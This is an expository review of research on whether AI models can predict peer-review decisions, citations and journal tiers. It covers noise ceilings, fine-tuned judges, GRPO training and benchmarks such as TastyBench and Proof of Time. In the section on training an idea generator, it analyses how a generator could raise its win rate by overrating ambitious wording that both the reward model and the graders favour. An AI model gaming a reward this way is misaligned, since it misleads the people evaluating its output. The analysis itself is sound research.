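Nobody knows the correct verdicts, but we can estimate how often a committee is right from how often two committees agree. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers in 2021. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77 gives p = (1 + √0.54)/2, or about 87%.

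That figure is too flattering, for two reasons. First, the formula ignores that most papers are rejected. Committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would agree on 64.9% of them, and the formula would then put their accuracy at 77%, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Second, the formula assumes that committees don't make the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They would agree on every paper, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%. A model that learned the same rule from examples would match their verdicts every time.

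Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) estimated the ceiling differently in *PaperScorer*. They assumed that each paper has its own probability of acceptance, rather than a correct verdict, and chose the spread of probabilities to fit the NeurIPS results. Even a judge that knew every paper's probability would predict only about 83% of decisions correctly. The ceiling is about 80% on a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, where rejecting everything scores 50%. They treat both figures as a rough guide, since the estimates depend on a single experiment.

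Judging by the 2021 results, a second committee would score about 67% on such a balanced test. That is the average of two rates: of the papers one committee accepted, the other accepted 49.4%, and of those it rejected, the other rejected 85.1%. A committee free to accept half of the papers would probably do somewhat better, but a learned judge that scores in the high sixties is close to what new human reviewers would achieve.

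### Predicting acceptance from the paper

Attempts to do this on public data began with *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018), which released 14,784 papers with their decisions and many of their reviews. The models were given the words of each abstract and 22 simple features, such as the length of the title and the number of equations. The best model predicted 65.3% of ICLR 2017 decisions correctly, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points without the feature for whether a paper had an appendix, and by 3.5 points without the one for whether the abstract contained "state of the art". These differences are uncertain because the test set must have held at most a few dozen papers. The model had no way to assess the research itself, and Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the features it used might either go along with strong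 papers or bias the reviewers.

Konan and colleagues had far more data, about 25,000 ICLR submissions. They removed the authors' names and other giveaways, then fine-tuned small open models to predict accept or reject without the reviews. One version used the text, and another used images of the pages, including the figures. The test papers came from 2025 and 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected.

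| Predictor | What it saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Length, references, topic words and similar counts | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | Text | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Page images | 65.6% |
| PaperScorer, fine-tuned | Text | 66.0% |
| PaperScorer, fine-tuned | Page images | 68.3% |

Guessing scores 50% on this test, but a more demanding baseline is the 61.1% achieved with a few counts, which require no understanding of the paper. The strongest single sign of acceptance was length. The best judge scores seven points above this baseline, and some of that gain may come from how papers look on the page, which is also a surface feature. All of the judges saw papers that authors could have revised in response to reviews, so they had slightly more information than the reviewers did at first.

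The same method reached 77.5% on a set of machine learning preprints, where simple features scored 62.5%. That result is harder to interpret because Konan and colleagues counted a preprint as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings, and the accepted papers were often versions uploaded after review. The judge trained on preprints also transferred poorly to ICLR, where it scored 60.7%, slightly below the simple features. Accuracy fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 for every kind of model, and judges trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026, which shows distribution shift within a single field.

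PaperScorer does well on the papers that reviewers rated highest and lowest, but is close to chance on those in the middle. It is also more accurate when it is more confident. It was right nearly 80% of the time on the ICLR papers where its confidence was at least 70%, which were about a third of the total. These results are consistent with much of the remaining error being noise in the labels. But its overall accuracy of 68% is well below the estimated ceiling of 80%, and we can't tell from the data whether a better judge could close the gap or whether the estimated ceiling is too high.

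Models predict decisions much more accurately when they also see the reviews. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), models that received the reviewers' ratings and comments correctly predicted 75–86% of ICLR decisions. But the reviewers had already done most of the judging by then. Using only the mean and spread of a paper's scores, plus the year, Huang could rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 93% of the time. Such a predictor shows how chairs turn scores into decisions, but it can't be used on an idea that nobody has reviewed.

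Two judges can also reach similar rankings for different reasons. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested two publicly released acceptance predictors by editing paragraphs of ICLR 2026 papers and scoring the papers again. How closely the predictors agreed on ranking papers did not show whether they would agree about the edits. An author who revised a paper to raise its score from one predictor therefore could not count on raising its score from the other.

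### Lenient and harsh models

A simpler approach is to ask a general model for a verdict without training it. Such models have a reputation for leniency. Gong and colleagues found that the models they prompted chose the favorable tiers too often, and suggest that training on human preferences makes models agreeable. In Konan's tests, the small model Qwen2.5 accepted at least 97% of papers before fine-tuning.

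Other models err in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 accepted from 39% to 74% of papers, depending on the dataset and on whether it saw text or images. When it ran as a coding agent that could open the files itself, it accepted only 10% of the ICLR papers and scored 55.3%. Newer models may behave differently, but an "accept" verdict means little until someone has checked how often the model accepts papers.

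A model with a badly placed threshold can still rank papers well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also running as an agent, predicted 61.2% of ICLR decisions correctly. But when Konan and colleagues compared its ratings for accepted and rejected papers, the accepted paper had the higher rating in about 71% of pairs. PaperScorer's figure was 74%, so most of its accuracy advantage over Claude came from a better-placed threshold. Developers can remove much of the problem by adjusting the threshold on a small set of labeled papers, or by asking for comparisons instead of verdicts.

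AI is already influencing the verdicts that future judges will learn from. Konan and colleagues cite a trial by Thakkar and colleagues (2026) in which 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show whether an AI reviewer would make good decisions. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2024) that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four recent conferences. If a learned judge and the reviewers rely on similar models, their errors are no longer independent, and the judge's measured accuracy could rise without its judgment improving.

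### Can noisy verdicts teach anything?

A skeptic could argue that if reviewers barely agree, their verdicts are mostly chance, and a model trained on them can learn nothing about merit. Erosheva and colleagues note that other researchers have used Pier's result to claim that peer review is completely arbitrary. Gong and colleagues accept that individual reviewers are unreliable but argue that a field's accumulated decisions still contain a usable signal.

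The arithmetic supports Gong and colleagues. Suppose that 1,000 papers share some real strength and all deserve acceptance, but committees get each one right only 60% of the time. About 600 will be labeled "accept", give or take 15 or so. Any one label is weak evidence, but the total is well above the 500 expected if the labels were random. If each label is right with probability q, this noise multiplies the difference in acceptance rates between good and bad papers by 2q − 1, so a model needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many examples to detect the difference as it would with perfect labels. That is 25 times as many when 60% of labels are right, but fewer than twice as many at 87%.

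There is some evidence that this happens in practice. PaperScorer was trained only on accept and reject labels, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with reviewers' average ratings, compared with 0.38 for a model trained on the reviews themselves. Gong's fine-tuned models also agreed with one another far more than the human panels did, with kappas of 0.50–0.60 against 0.03–0.05. This is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes.

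So the strong form of the skeptic's view is wrong, but averaging doesn't correct mistakes that a whole field shares. And while a funder can ask twelve people about the same proposal, an archive usually holds one decision per paper, so a model has to average over similar papers. It will therefore learn most about common kinds of paper and least about unusual ones, because the archive contains few examples of them.

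Cortes and Lawrence also argue against too much consistency. Any committee will make mistakes, but if different committees make different ones, one conference can reject a good paper of an unpopular kind and the next can accept it. If every conference used the same learned judge, they would all reject the good papers it undervalued.

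## Can a paper's citations be predicted from its text?

Citation counts might be a steadier label than acceptance decisions, because they combine the choices of everyone who later writes about the subject rather than the views of a few reviewers. But researchers often find papers through the references in other papers, so one citation makes the next more likely, and a paper that is lucky early on can stay ahead.

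### From early citations to text

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built this feedback into a model of how papers collect citations. In their model, a paper's chance of being cited at any moment is proportional to the number of citations it already has, to a factor that fades as the paper ages, and to its "fitness", which stands for how strongly the research community responds to it. Its total citations t days after publication are then

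c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as t grows. The constant m is the average length of a reference list, set here at 30. The other three numbers are specific to each paper: λ is its relative fitness, μ sets how soon its citations arrive, and σ sets how long they keep coming. In the long run the total approaches m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on fitness. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and one with λ = 2 ends up with about 192, nearly four times as many.

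The model, fitted to the first five years of citations for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s, predicted a range for each paper's total citations 30 years after publication. The real total fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. Predicting a range is easier than predicting the exact count, because a range can be wide, but rival models did much worse.

The method can't help an editor judge a new paper, because it needs years of citations and doesn't use the text. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided asking what makes a paper fit. They also found that early citations are least informative about the papers that eventually collect the most, since a discovery that departs from current thinking takes longer to catch on. The model also can't predict revivals. Citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

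According to *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), early attempts to predict a newly published paper's future citations fed hand-picked features of its content, authors and venue into standard statistical models. Later systems used embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. *MIRAI* cites a 2024 study by Vital and colleagues that used only titles and abstracts and was 80% accurate at sorting papers above or below a citation cutoff.

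Their own system converts a title and abstract into 4,096 numbers, adds the publication date, and feeds these to a small neural network that takes about five minutes to train. They tested it on 62,555 papers from early 2024 using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with citations over the next two years. When they prompted GPT-4o to estimate each paper's citations, without training it for the task, the correlation was 0.34. The test mixes computer science with mathematics and physics, so a model can get part of such a correlation just by recognizing that a paper belongs to a heavily cited field.

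The same system was worse at predicting PageRank, which gives more weight to a citation from a paper that is itself well cited. For papers from 2021, the correlation was 0.62 with five-year citations but 0.47 with PageRank. Li and Jacobson suggest that PageRank is harder to infer from the text because it also depends on how much the citing papers are cited.

Some systems use more than the text. *LLM4Impact* (2026) gives a language model a paper's authors, institution, venue and citation graph as well as its title and abstract. This information may improve a forecast, but a model trained on it can learn to favor famous names.

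### Luck that the text cannot reveal

Historians have only one record of which papers succeeded, so they can't check whether the same papers would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran that check with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

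Different songs became hits in the eight worlds. The experimenters measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Market shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Hits were also bigger in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

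Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not remove it. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, experimenters inverted the displayed popularity of the songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

Researchers are probably less influenced by popularity than teenagers choosing music, since they usually have some reason to cite a paper. But citations show evidence of the same feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed from their model the advantage that papers get from already having citations, the model still described rarely cited papers well but failed on papers with medium or high impact.

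The experiment implies that noise limits a learned judge's accuracy to well below 100% when it compares papers of similar quality. The limit is much higher when one paper is very good and the other very poor. The experiment also exposes a gap between the measure of potential impact and the labels in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong et al.). The paper measures potential impact by expected citations, which are an average over all the ways events could have turned out, but it takes its labels from the citations that papers actually received.

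### Training a judge on 720,341 pairs

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of preprints, and paired papers from the same subcategory and around the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

They then trained existing language models by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model writes eight separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a final choice of A or B. An answer earns a reward r of 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

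advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, so it learns mainly from pairs it gets right only some of the time. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the original model keep the changes gradual.

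Nobody tells the model what to look for. The reward depends only on the final letter, so the model can earn it with poor reasoning.

Tong and colleagues ran the main test on 1,000 pairs of held-out papers, with wider citation gaps than in training. In each pair, the better-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

### Why a judge that always answers "A" gets 0%

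Language models that compare two texts often favor whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. To account for this, Tong and colleagues show each pair of papers in both orders and measure order-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the better-cited paper both times. A judge that always picks the first paper scores 0%, because it is wrong in one of the two orders for every pair, although its ordinary pairwise accuracy would be 50%. A judge that guesses independently each time scores 25%. A judge that picks the same paper in both orders for a reason unrelated to citations, such as a shorter title, scores about 50%.

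The method prevents a model from getting credit for favoring one position, but it also exaggerates the benefit of training when the original model was strongly biased by position. The Qwen2.5 models, an open family in several sizes, show this pattern.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 56.6 |
| 3 | 28.0% | 72.8% | 44.8 |
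| 7 | 50.2% | 76.6% | 26.4 |
| 14 | 58.2% | 79.9% | 21.7 |
| 32 | 63.5% | 81.5% | 18.0 |

The smallest model gains the most, but much of that gain may come from learning to ignore the order of the papers. Its initial score of 5.3% can't mean that it consistently picked the wrong papers, because reversing its answers would then have made it an excellent judge. A model that answers by position on 91% of pairs and picks the right paper on 60% of the rest would have an order-consistent accuracy of 0.09 × 0.60, or about 5%, and an ordinary accuracy of about 51%. If training taught it to ignore position but nothing about papers, it would be right on 60% of all pairs, raising its order-consistent accuracy by 55 points and its ordinary accuracy by nine.

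The stronger models are also affected, but less. If a model's order-consistent accuracy is c, its ordinary accuracy lies between c and (1 + c)/2, because it may have been right in one order on each pair it failed. Training raised the order-consistent accuracy of Qwen3-30B, the base of the best judge, from 69.7% to 82.7%, so its ordinary accuracy was between 69.7% and 84.9% before training and between 82.7% and 91.4% after. Some of the 13-point gain may come from answers that depend less on order rather than from better judgment.

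### How well the trained judge predicts citations

The trained 30B judge scored 82.7%, which is high for a test that shows only titles, abstracts and dates. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points.

GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, scored 81.6% on the same pairs with no training on them. The judge led by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. The judge did better in mathematics and physics, while GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. So one of the most capable models at the time could already predict citations about as well as a small model with 720,341 exemplars.

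GPT-5.4's predictions may have relied partly on information about the papers that it memorized in training. The main test contains only papers from before 2025, and the model's training text probably discussed well-cited papers more often than obscure ones. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) proposes measuring a paper's impact by what language models have memorized about it.

For the trained judges, Tong and colleagues ruled this explanation out with newer papers. On 904 pairs from 2025, with citations counted in July 2026, the 30B judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. Its base model was released at the end of July 2025, so the base model's training data couldn't have included anything about papers from September to December. On the 194 pairs from those months, training raised the judge's score from 69.6% to 81.4%. However, these papers had been out for less than 11 months when the citations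 were counted, so the results are little evidence of how well the judge can predict citations for the slow-starting discoveries that Wang and colleagues found hardest to predict.

### Other fields and other labels

Tong and colleagues also tested the judges on kinds of papers and labels they had not been trained on. The table gives order-consistent accuracy for the 30B model.

| Label to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
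|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ICLR result is far higher than PaperScorer's 68.3% on accept and reject decisions, but the test was much easier. Tong and colleagues dropped the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then used only the top and bottom tenth by average rating in each year. The two papers in a pair typically differ by about six points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers agree well about papers at these extremes, and PaperScorer also performed best on them.

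Altmetric measures the online attention a paper gets, including mentions in social media, news stories, blogs and policy documents. A judge trained on citations predicts this attention at least as well as it predicts citations. That might be because good work attracts both, or because the judge has learned which subjects people like to talk about.

To test whether training in one field helps in others, they trained separate judges on computer science pairs alone. The 30B version improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Its overall score was 76.4%, well below the 82.7% it reached when trained on every field. Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same when trained on computer science alone (81.8%) as on every field (81.5%), although computer science supplies only about a tenth of the pairs. Much of what these models learn therefore isn't specific to a field. But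 some of it may not concern science at all, since a model that learns from computer science pairs to ignore the order in which papers are presented will also score higher in physics.

The biology test used preprints from bioRxiv, which was not a source of training data. The 30B model gained 5.6 points on this test, a difference of just nine pairs.

### Controls for author, institution and topic

A judge might predict citations by recognizing a famous laboratory from a paper's subject and style, even without seeing names. To control for this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subcategories. As a second control, they used embeddings to find 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics.

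On these two sets, training raised the scores of the 4B and 30B models by 8.3 to 11.8 points, compared with 19.2 and 13.0 points respectively on the main test. So the 30B model kept most of its gain under the controls, while the 4B model lost a larger part of its gain. This is good evidence that the judges do more than recognize laboratories and broad topics. But two papers by one professor on one topic can differ in how fashionable the method is or how confidently the abstract describes it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the controls can't remove every bias in citations.

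### Using the judge to train an idea generator

Tong and colleagues next used the 4B judge as a reward model for a second system, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research. They gave it 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, and for each paper it wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the fraction of its seven comparisons that it won. They then used GRPO to train Scientific Thinker to produce more ideas like those with high rewards.

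The trained generator and its untrained version each proposed an idea from the same paper, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea would collect more citations. The trained 30B generator won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% of another 200 that started from papers published after the training material. Training also raised its average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%.

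When an untrained 4B model replaced the judge as the reward model, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of the first set of contests and 70.5% of the second. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came from training the generator to score well with a language model, whether or not that model had learned from citations.

The graders are also language models, and nobody carried out the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote was 84.4% accurate on their test of real papers. But those papers describe completed work, whereas the claims in a generated abstract aren't limited by what anyone has found. If the reward model and the graders both overrate ambitious wording, the generator could raise its win rate by using more of it. Tong and colleagues accept that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

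Li and Jacobson's experiment shows how much the choice of grader can matter. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 proposals by combining an influential older paper with a promising new one. In one version, their citation predictor chose the new paper and the best proposal, and in another Haiku made both choices. GPT-5.4 judged Haiku's selection better in 62% of 300 trials and the citation predictor's in 22%, with the rest tied. When the citation predictor was the grader, it scored its own selection higher 96% of the time, which was almost inevitable because it had already picked the proposal it rated highest. GPT-5.4 isn't a neutral grader either, because Li and Jacobson note that language models with similar training may have similar preferences. They stopped at 32 proposals partly because a longer search would be more likely to find one that the predictor rated highly only because of its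 flaws.

### TastyBench and citation speed

Other tests have given much worse results. *TastyBench* (2025) tests whether models can choose good AI research projects. It measures a project's success by citation velocity, the rate at which the resulting paper gains citations. The benchmark started with papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept those with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by average monthly citations over the first 15 months.

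A language model then summarized the core idea of each abstract in a paragraph, leaving out the results. Other models compared the ideas in pairs, and the developers turned the choices into a ranking using Elo ratings, a system from chess that works much like the Bradley-Terry model. The score is the correlation between this ranking and the real one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally poorly. Changing the prompt to ask which project to pursue, rather than which would gain citations faster, made no difference. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much either. The developers conclude that frontier models of the time did not have superhuman research taste, but they don't claim the models were worse than people, because they had no human scores for comparison.

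Human experts might not do any better. All 38 papers already had a fair number of citations, and NeurIPS reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers. The test also can't distinguish no skill from slight skill, because with only 38 papers, a judge with no skill would get a correlation between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 19 samples out of 20.

### What the Proof of Time score measures

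In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models to forecast events after a fixed date, using only information from before it. In the citation tasks, a model sees four papers from the same 2025 conference on language processing. It must pick the one with the most citations in November 2025, rank all four, or put papers into broad citation ranges. Models working as agents can also search a collection of earlier papers and their citation counts, but not the internet.

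Gemini 3 Pro scored highest overall, at 55.8% with a limit of 50 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 41.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 40.1%. These scores combine the citation tasks, which make up a little over half of the items, with predictions of paper awards, professors' research directions and AI benchmark scores, so they are not comparable with Tong's 82.7%.

Answers on Proof of Time must also match exactly, which lowers scores. Suppose a judge is right about any two papers 80% of the time and its errors are independent. To pick the best of four papers, it must get three comparisons right, so it would succeed 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 25% for guessing. To rank all four, it must get six right, so it would succeed 26% of the time (0.8⁶), compared with about 4% for guessing. Real errors aren't independent, so this conversion is rough, but it shows that a good pairwise judge could have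 an unimpressive score on Proof of Time.

The score also depends partly on how well a model uses its tools. Ye and colleagues examined 1,759 agent runs and found that 28.7% hit the message limit without finishing, often because the agent was stuck in a loop. Increasing the limit from 15 to 50 messages raised scores by 12 to 29 points, depending on the model. On the citation tasks, agents with tools scored about ten points higher than models that answered directly.

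Predicting awards was harder. Models had to sort 2025 papers into four tiers, from the secondary "Findings" track up to best paper, and none of the 11 models placed more than 34% correctly in the agent setting. Tools made little difference on average. NeurIPS committees had similar trouble agreeing on which papers deserved special attention.

### Training, citation gaps and input text

Tong and colleagues trained their judges, while the other two tests used models without further training. Training clearly matters for smaller models, but it explains little of the gap between these results for frontier models, because GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on Tong's test without it. A few examples in a prompt may be no substitute for training. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that showing a model similar papers could bring its ratings closer to those of experts,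 but did not consistently bring them closer to citations.

The size of the citation gaps between papers probably explains more. Suppose the natural logarithm of a paper's citation count is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one predictable from the text and the other due to luck, each with a standard deviation of 1. Even a judge that predicts the first part perfectly will often pick the less-cited of two papers when their counts are close.

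| Citations of the better-cited paper | Accuracy of a perfect reader |
|---|---|
| 20% more than the other | 54% |
| Twice as many | 64% |
| Four times as many | 76% |
| Ten times as many | 88% |

The assumption that skill and luck contribute equally is arbitrary, but accuracy rises with the citation gap for any mixture of the two. Tong's main test includes only pairs in which one paper has at least twice as many citations as the other. TastyBench ranks all of its papers, including neighbors that may differ by a few citations a month. Proof of Time uses papers that had only months to collect citations, and it matches them by conference and year rather than selecting them for wide gaps. The same judge could therefore look excellent on Tong's test and mediocre on the other two.

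The models also read different text. Tong's judges read the original title and abstract, which often report how well a method worked and may name a system that appeared in the model's training data. TastyBench removes both the results and the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with citation speed when it read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. Those results would not be available to someone choosing between projects that have not started.

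## Can the choices of journal and news editors be learned?

Editors choose papers before anyone has cited them, and their choices are public. Gong and colleagues used these choices to train models to judge papers in eight social sciences. In management, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers themselves. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation figures and published rankings. Each paper received the tier of its journal.

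A language model then condensed each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words. One pitch, for a study of whether listing video gaming on a résumé affects an applicant's chances, covers the reason for asking, the gap in earlier research, the theory and the claimed contribution. It also includes the design of the experiment, which compared gaming with volleyball at two levels of skill. The pitches therefore still contain some information about methods, although Gong and colleagues describe them as having none.

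They fine-tuned three inexpensive models in each field on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches. This took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of processor time in total. The tests used 200 new pitches per field, except in management, which had 120, with equal numbers from each tier.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
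| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Guessing scores 25%. Training improved every model in every field, by 35 points on average. The figures for the best models are slightly too high because Gong and colleagues picked each one after seeing the test results, but the gains are far too large for this selection to explain.

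### Editors and frontier models on the same pitches

In management, two panels of people and eleven frontier models from early 2026 rated the same 120 pitches. The expert panel had 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. The junior panel had 174 doctoral students and early-career researchers, who rated about 15 each. The models rated every pitch, using a prompt that explained what counts as novel and useful.

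| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |

The editors' majority votes leave out ties, so their figure covers only 89 pitches. The averaged probabilities of two fine-tuned models scored 62.9% on the same 89, so the ties don't explain the gap. Neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted which editors did well.

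The comparison still favors the models. They were trained on thousands of pitches in the same format, with the answers included, while the editors had seen none. The survey also asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, and the researchers marked a rating wrong if it differed from the journal's tier, even when the editor thought a leading journal had published a dull idea.

The editors' kappa was 0.047, barely above chance. But kappa gives a disagreement between the top two tiers the same weight as one between the top and bottom tiers. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for the order of the tiers, was 0.307. The editors therefore shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

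The frontier models had a similar problem. Six of the eleven never used the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Because each tier had 30 pitches, a model that puts 87% in one tier can score at most 38%, even if all its other answers are right. Comparing two pitches doesn't require deciding where one tier ends and the next begins, and Gong and colleagues tried this with 300 pairs. GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the higher tier 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.7%. So general models could already rank these pitches fairly well, and much of training's gain on the four-tier test probably came from learning where to divide the tiers. The editors did not take the pairwise test, which might have narrowed their gap too.

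The editors also noticed things the models missed. Of the 89 pitches, only the pair of models was right on 32, only the editors were right on 13, and both were right on 24. Nobody has a perfect rule for choosing between them, but such a rule would have scored 77.5%.

### Shorter pitches, older papers and other fields

In the first of several further tests on the management models, Gong and colleagues cut each pitch to a statement of 40 to 60 words, which removed most of the theory and the claims about its contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had done about equally well on full pitches, scoring 55.0% and 57.5%. On the short statements, GPT-4.1 fell only to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano fell to 33.3%. The small model apparently depended on details of the longer format, which a test in the training format could not have revealed.

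Gong and colleagues also trained a model on papers from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on the new pitches, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. It rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which they attribute to rising standards at the top journals. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, which may account for part of the drop.

The models trained only on management did worst in other fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% accuracy across the other seven, and the three smaller models averaged 32% to 33%. Models trained in those fields averaged 65.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no such training, averaged 34.3% across all eight fields. If the management models had mainly learned general signs of a good idea, they should have done much better in sociology or economics. But they used the "strong" tier too often in every new field, so their accuracy may understate how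 well they could rank the pitches.

A model that is right 59% of the time could still be useful if its confidence shows which predictions are likely to be right. Gong and colleagues ranked each model's predictions by the probability it gave to its chosen tier. Accuracy on the most confident tenth averaged 94.6% across fields, although a tenth is only 20 pitches per field, or 12 in management. On the most confident quarter, the management models scored between 73% and 80%. The researchers propose using the models' predictions when confidence is high and sending the other pitches to people. GPT-5.5 was extremely overconfident, and its probabilities were little help in identifying its correct answers.

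When all four management models agreed about a pitch from the exceptional tier, they were right 14 times out of 14. This figure doesn't measure how often a unanimous verdict of "exceptional" is correct, which is what an editor needs to know, because an editor doesn't know the true tier in advance. Across all tiers, the four models agreed on 51 pitches and were right on 36 of them, or 71%.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning before naming a tier. These models reached 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the models trained only to name the tier. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgment is tacit and that putting it into words makes it worse.

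The reward is another possible explanation. A model earned 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighboring one, provided its reasoning matched its answer. If it had no idea which tier was right, a middle tier would earn 0.4 points on average, (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4, while the top or bottom tier would earn 0.325. The reward therefore encouraged the model to choose a middle tier when unsure, but the test gave no credit for neighboring tiers. The citation judges that Tong and colleagues trained also wrote out their reasoning, and those judges did well at comparing papers.

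### Does a low score before training rule out surface cues?

A journal's tier is correlated with its subject matter, so a model could learn which topics belong to which tier without judging any idea. Gong and colleagues argue against this because models not trained for this task scored close to 25%, even though their pretraining data probably included a lot about which journals are prestigious. If surface cues were enough to identify the tier, they say, those models would have done better.

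A simple example shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose a field has four journals, one in each tier, and all their papers are equally good. The exceptional journal publishes only on memory, the strong one on sleep, the fair one on sport and the limited one on religion. A newcomer guessing the tier of each pitch has no reason to match any topic with any tier, so on average she gets 25% right. After seeing one labeled pitch from each journal, she gets 100% right because she knows which topic goes with which tier, but she has learned nothing about what makes a paper good.

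A low score before training therefore rules out only the cues that the model already connects with prestige and would use when asked. In the standard prompts, Gong and colleagues asked the models to judge the idea's contribution, or its novelty and usefulness, and did not name any journals. They also tried a prompt that defined the tiers by well-known lists of journals. The models then listed journals in their reasoning and matched each pitch to a journal by topic and style. The researchers excluded this prompt from the main comparison because it leaked the venue, but the models' reasoning shows that the pitches contain clues to the journal.

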